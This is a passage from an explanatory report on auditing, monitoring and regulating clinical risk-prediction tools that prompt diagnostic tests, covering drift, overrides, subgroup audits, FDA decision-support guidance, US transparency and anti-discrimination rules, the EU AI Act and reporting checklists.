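
The objection is much weaker for patients just below the threshold, who lose almost nothing if chance decides whether they get the test. A hospital could randomize only these patients and use gentler methods for the rest.

One such method is to start with a cheaper or safer test and reserve the invasive one for patients whose first result is abnormal. For catheterization, the first test could be a CT scan of the heart's arteries, although this still involves radiation. The audit will not find cases that the first test misses, so its count of cases will be a minimum.

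Following patients through hospital records and death registers costs far less and does not harm them. It works best for conditions that soon become apparent, such as heart attacks. Slow diseases may take years to show up in the records, and by then the hospital will have replaced the model. Deaths among frail patients can also be mistaken for missed diagnoses.

Hospitals can also randomize the alerts instead of the tests. Walsh and colleagues are doing this at four Tennessee hospitals, in a trial due to run from October 2025 to September 2027. A calculation based on each patient's record number and admission date assigns half of the eligible patients to alerts and half to usual care for their whole stay. Doctors make the final decision in both groups. The ethics board waived consent, partly because preventive drugs are already standard care and the alert only reminds doctors of them.

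This design shows whether the alerts help, which an audit sample can't. But every patient in the trial has a predicted risk of 3.6% or more, so the trial provides no information about clots in patients below that threshold. An ordering tool could collect some of this information by also showing alerts for a few randomly chosen patients just below the threshold. Each alert would have to state the patient's real predicted risk, so that doctors don't mistake these patients for high-risk ones.

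### Drift, and success that looks like failure

Drift can come from changes in the patients, the equipment or the way doctors practise, and it doesn't always make predictions wrong. If the invented clinic starts seeing more patients whose risk really is 30%, the model will correctly flag more people. A faulty blood analyser can also make it flag more people, but then its predictions are wrong. A jump in alerts is therefore a reason to check the inputs and results before deciding whether to recalibrate the model.

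Successful use can make a sound model look wrong when the model predicts something that doctors can prevent. Walsh and colleagues' hospitals had 562 clots in 12,946 earlier hospital stays of the kind the trial will include, or 4.3%. The researchers hope the alerts will halve this to about 2.2%. Suppose the model is well calibrated and the alerts work as hoped:

1. Patients with alerts have half as many clots as the model predicted, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.5.
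2. A statistician who doesn't allow for the treatment concludes that the model overstates risk, and halves the predictions.
3. A patient whose risk without the drug is 5% now has a predicted risk of 2.5%, below the threshold, and her doctor gets no alert.
4. Fewer patients get the drug, and the clots return.

The group without alerts prevents this mistake because its clot rate still reflects ordinary care. Walsh and colleagues plan to check the model's calibration and discrimination in that group. They don't plan to detect or correct drift during the two-year trial, so if the model deteriorates, the alerts may seem less useful than they were at the start.

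Tools that prompt tests are less exposed to this problem, because a scan looks for disease that is already present, which an alert can't prevent. The problem does arise when the model assesses patients who have already been scanned. Of the 80 patients with a predicted risk of 30% at the invented clinic, about 53 will have a negative scan. Only two or three of those 53 will have the disease, so their real risk is now 4.5%. If the model doesn't use earlier scans as an input, it will still predict 30% for them next year, and the audit will show that it overstates risk. The right fix is to give the model the earlier result or to handle recently scanned patients separately. Lowering every prediction would harm new patients, for whom 30% is still correct.

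Because its drift went uncorrected, the European chest pain table overstated risk for years until cardiologists replaced its probabilities in 2019. The table was a page in a guideline, so there was no software to switch off. A model inside a hospital's record system can spread the same error through thousands of orders, but its log also makes the error easier to find.

### What to review, and when to stop

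*Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* proposes monitoring changes in scanners and patients, performance by patient group, and failures. For the invented clinic, with 1,000 patients a month, a schedule might look like this:

| How often | Measure | Expected | Investigate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | Patients with missing inputs | The rate in the silent trial | The rate doubles |
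| Monthly | Patients above the threshold | 20% | Below 16% or above 24% |
| Monthly | Yield among flagged patients | 18% | Below 10% or above 26% |
| Quarterly | Observed-to-expected ratio among flagged patients | 1.0 | Below 0.8 or above 1.2 |
| Quarterly | Overrides, by reason and department | The rate in the first months | A sharp rise or fall |
| Yearly | Cases in the audit sample | 6 of 300 | 11 or more |
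| Yearly | Prices and treatments behind the threshold | No change | The threshold would move |

The limits allow for chance. In a typical quarter, the clinic expects 108 cases among 600 flagged patients, and if the model is correct, the actual number will rarely differ from this by more than 20%. If doctors scan only half of the flagged patients, as in EAGLE, the limits must be wider and the results will describe only the patients whom doctors chose to scan.

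When an input breaks, the clinic should suspend the tool the same day, because statistical correction cannot fix predictions made from wrong data. When the inputs are sound but a second sample confirms that the predicted risks are wrong, the clinic should recalibrate the model and run the new version silently before showing its predictions to doctors. *TRIAGE* notes that silent running can reveal calibration drift without affecting care.

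The clinic should shut the tool down if the model no longer ranks patients usefully, if its net benefit falls below that of scanning everyone or no one, or if a pattern of errors seriously harms patients. Someone must have the authority to do this without waiting for a committee. The threshold for shutdown should be lower for a tool that cancels tests than for one that prompts them.

Little is known about how often hospitals do any of this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many recommendations about ownership, reporting and retiring old models, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or withdraw models in routine practice. The schedule above is therefore a reasoned proposal, and no study has shown that following it improves care.

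#### Overrides

Auditors who look only at patient outcomes may blame the model when a tool fails because doctors ignore it. In a trial of about 17,000 hospital stays between November 2020 and January 2022, Vanderbilt University Medical Center tested a model that predicts blood clots in children. The model identified high-risk children accurately, but clot rates were similar in the groups with and without its advice. Doctors had followed the advice to start a blood thinner only 25.8% of the time. They were worried about major bleeding, although none occurred in the children who got the drug on the model's advice.

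Without the override record, the hospital might have spent months improving a model that was already accurate. The record doesn't prove that following the advice would have worked, since the children doctors declined to treat may have been those least likely to benefit.

The invented clinic can check whether its doctors' overrides are sound by following the patients whose scans they declined. Suppose doctors decline 60 of 200 suggested scans. If those patients have a risk of 5%, the doctors correctly identified lower-risk patients among those the model flagged, and each override saved $290 on average. If their risk is 18%, the same as for all flagged patients, the doctors were in effect skipping scans at random, and the 60 overrides cost $124,560. The override rate is 30% in both cases, so the clinic can't tell from the rate alone whether to retrain the doctors or the model.

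#### Patient groups

An audit should compare patient groups on calibration, the share of patients flagged, the share of suggestions that doctors override, and the rate of disease among patients below the threshold. Checking calibration alone is not enough, because a model can be well calibrated for two groups even if doctors act on its alerts for only one of them.

Small groups are hard to audit. If a group makes up 5% of the invented clinic's patients, the model would flag about 120 of them in a year, with 22 expected cases among them. Chance alone could put the observed-to-expected ratio anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.4. The yearly audit sample would include only about 15 people from the group, with less than one expected case. The clinic would have to sample the group more heavily, combine several years of data or share data with other hospitals.

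Trials have the same difficulty. Walsh and colleagues plan to check their model by age, race and ethnicity, and insurance status in the group without alerts. With about 1,100 patients and a 4.3% clot rate, that group should have around 48 clots. A subgroup containing a tenth of those patients would have about five clots, too few to show anything but a large error in the model's predictions.

### When US regulators treat the software as a medical device

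US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. The FDA revised this guidance on January 6, 2026, replacing a version from 2022, and made a small correction on January 29. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory device, or a pattern such as an ECG tracing or a genetic sequence.
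2. It works with medical information of the kind clinicians discuss, such as symptoms, a radiologist's report or a single blood result.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace or direct her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

EchoNext and AISmartDensity can't qualify, because one analyses ECG tracings and the other mammograms. For models that use ordinary records, the answer depends on details. The guidance includes several examples close to test ordering:

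| What the software does | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Lists diagnostic tests in order of priority, based on symptoms | Exempt if the doctor can review the basis | Offers options for a doctor to consider |
| Suggests considering an extra breast ultrasound, based on family history, past mammogram results and a genetic result in the record | Exempt on the same condition | Uses reported results, not images |
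| Warns that a test order duplicates an earlier one | Exempt on the same condition | Advises the doctor about an order |
| Finds a possible irregular rhythm in a series of heartbeat intervals and recommends follow-up tests | Device | Analyses a pattern |
| Identifies a possible heart attack from reported ECG changes and blood results | Device | Supports an urgent decision |

Urgency matters because a doctor in a hurry can't review the basis for a recommendation, and the FDA expects automation bias to increase. For the same reason, the FDA treats risk scores differently depending on how soon the predicted event would happen. It doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker, even though the software gives a single answer. But it will oversee software that predicts a heart problem within the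 next 24 hours as a device. A model for stable patients at a chest pain clinic might therefore go unregulated, while a very similar one in the emergency department would be regulated.

Software that would otherwise be exempt can also count as a device if its developer documents it poorly. In one FDA example, software uses the written mammogram report and other records to suggest follow-up options. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but it still counts as a device because the developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables most influenced each suggestion.

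For exempt software, the guidance recommends only a plain description of the data, method and validation results, and a notice when a patient's inputs are missing or unexpected. It sets no standard for calibration, doesn't call for audits after launch, and doesn't require hospitals to check a model on their own patients. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the fourth criterion in other ways. Makers of devices have further duties, which can include getting FDA clearance or approval before sale, but the guidance doesn't set these out.

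### US rules on transparency and discrimination

The most detailed US disclosure rule for predictive tools is about to end. It applies to electronic health record software with federal certification, which hospitals need for some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, such software has had to give users access to 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These facts include who built and funded the tool, its intended use, its training data, its performance in validation and how the developer would monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists uses that the developer considers out of scope and any use of demographic data. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools.

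The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency that runs the certification programme, removed these requirements in a rule it published on October 28, 2026. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule takes effect on December 27, 60 days after publication, with some parts following on January 1, 2027. As of early December, the old requirements therefore remain formally in force for a few more weeks. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, gives the expected saving as $1.55 billion for the whole rule, most of which concerns other matters.

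The old rule required developers to disclose how they had validated a tool, but it didn't require good calibration or make hospitals audit anything. It helped hospitals by letting them get the information without negotiating for it. From January, a hospital that wants the same 31 facts will have to ask for them in the contract.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation extends the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include paper flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. The hospital itself must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of the protected characteristics as an input, and then to reduce the risk that they lead to discrimination. Nearly every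 clinical risk model uses age, so this duty will cover most tools for ordering tests.

This duty has applied since May 2025. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the regulation, but only where they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) lists the affected provisions, which don't include § 92.210 on decision support tools, and confirms that the rest of the regulation remains in force. It is unclear how strictly the department will enforce § 92.210. The American College of Radiology cited changed priorities, a reorganization and the removal of online compliance material as reasons for doubt.

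Of the US rules described here, Section 92.210 gives a hospital the strongest legal reason to audit by patient group. The section doesn't mention calibration or prescribe an audit, but a hospital that had never compared the tool's errors between groups would struggle to show that it had made reasonable efforts to reduce discrimination.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Lawyers had disagreed about whether the Act's high-risk rules would also apply to software already covered by device law. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a political agreement in May 2026 settled that they will.

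Those rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 to delay them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must comply from December 2, 2027. Until the 2028 date, an ordering tool that counts as a medical device has to meet the EU's existing device regulations. After that, MedTech Europe expects it to face both sets of requirements, according to its *AI Digital Health Newsletter*. However, the Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit an AI Act duty where device law already gives equal protection.

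The duties for high-risk systems go beyond disclosure to include documented data governance, human oversight, traceability and monitoring after a product is on the market (Gitau, 2026, *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*). Monitoring is the closest of these to an audit, and it is mainly the responsibility of the company that supplies the system. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no standard for calibration and doesn't require a random sample of patients below the threshold. A company's monitoring plan could collect results only from flagged patients, so a hospital should ask how the plan would detect missed cases.

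European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, which makes it hard to check whether a model works equally well for everyone. The AI Act already let suppliers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus now helps hospitals with audits by extending this permission to organisations that use the systems, in exceptional cases where it is strictly necessary and with safeguards. The Omnibus also requires both suppliers and users to support their staff's understanding of AI, without setting a level that staff must reach.

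### Voluntary reporting standards

TRIPOD+AI, published by an international group of researchers in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test a prediction model. Researchers use it to report who their patients were, how they handled missing data, and how they measured performance, including calibration. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, is for the first small studies in which clinicians use a tool on real patients. It covers safety, how people and software work together, and, according to Gitau, how the tool communicates its uncertainty. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends following DECIDE-AI when studying overrides and automation bias.

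Neither TRIPOD+AI nor DECIDE-AI sets a minimum level of performance, so a study can follow TRIPOD+AI fully and still report that its model is badly calibrated. The standards are most useful to a hospital before it buys a tool, when it can ask the vendor for a completed TRIPOD+AI checklist from the validation study and a DECIDE-AI report from the first hospital that used the tool. A vendor with a good AUROC but no calibration plot will have to leave part of the checklist blank, and a vendor whose tool has run only on old records won't have a DECIDE-AI report to supply.
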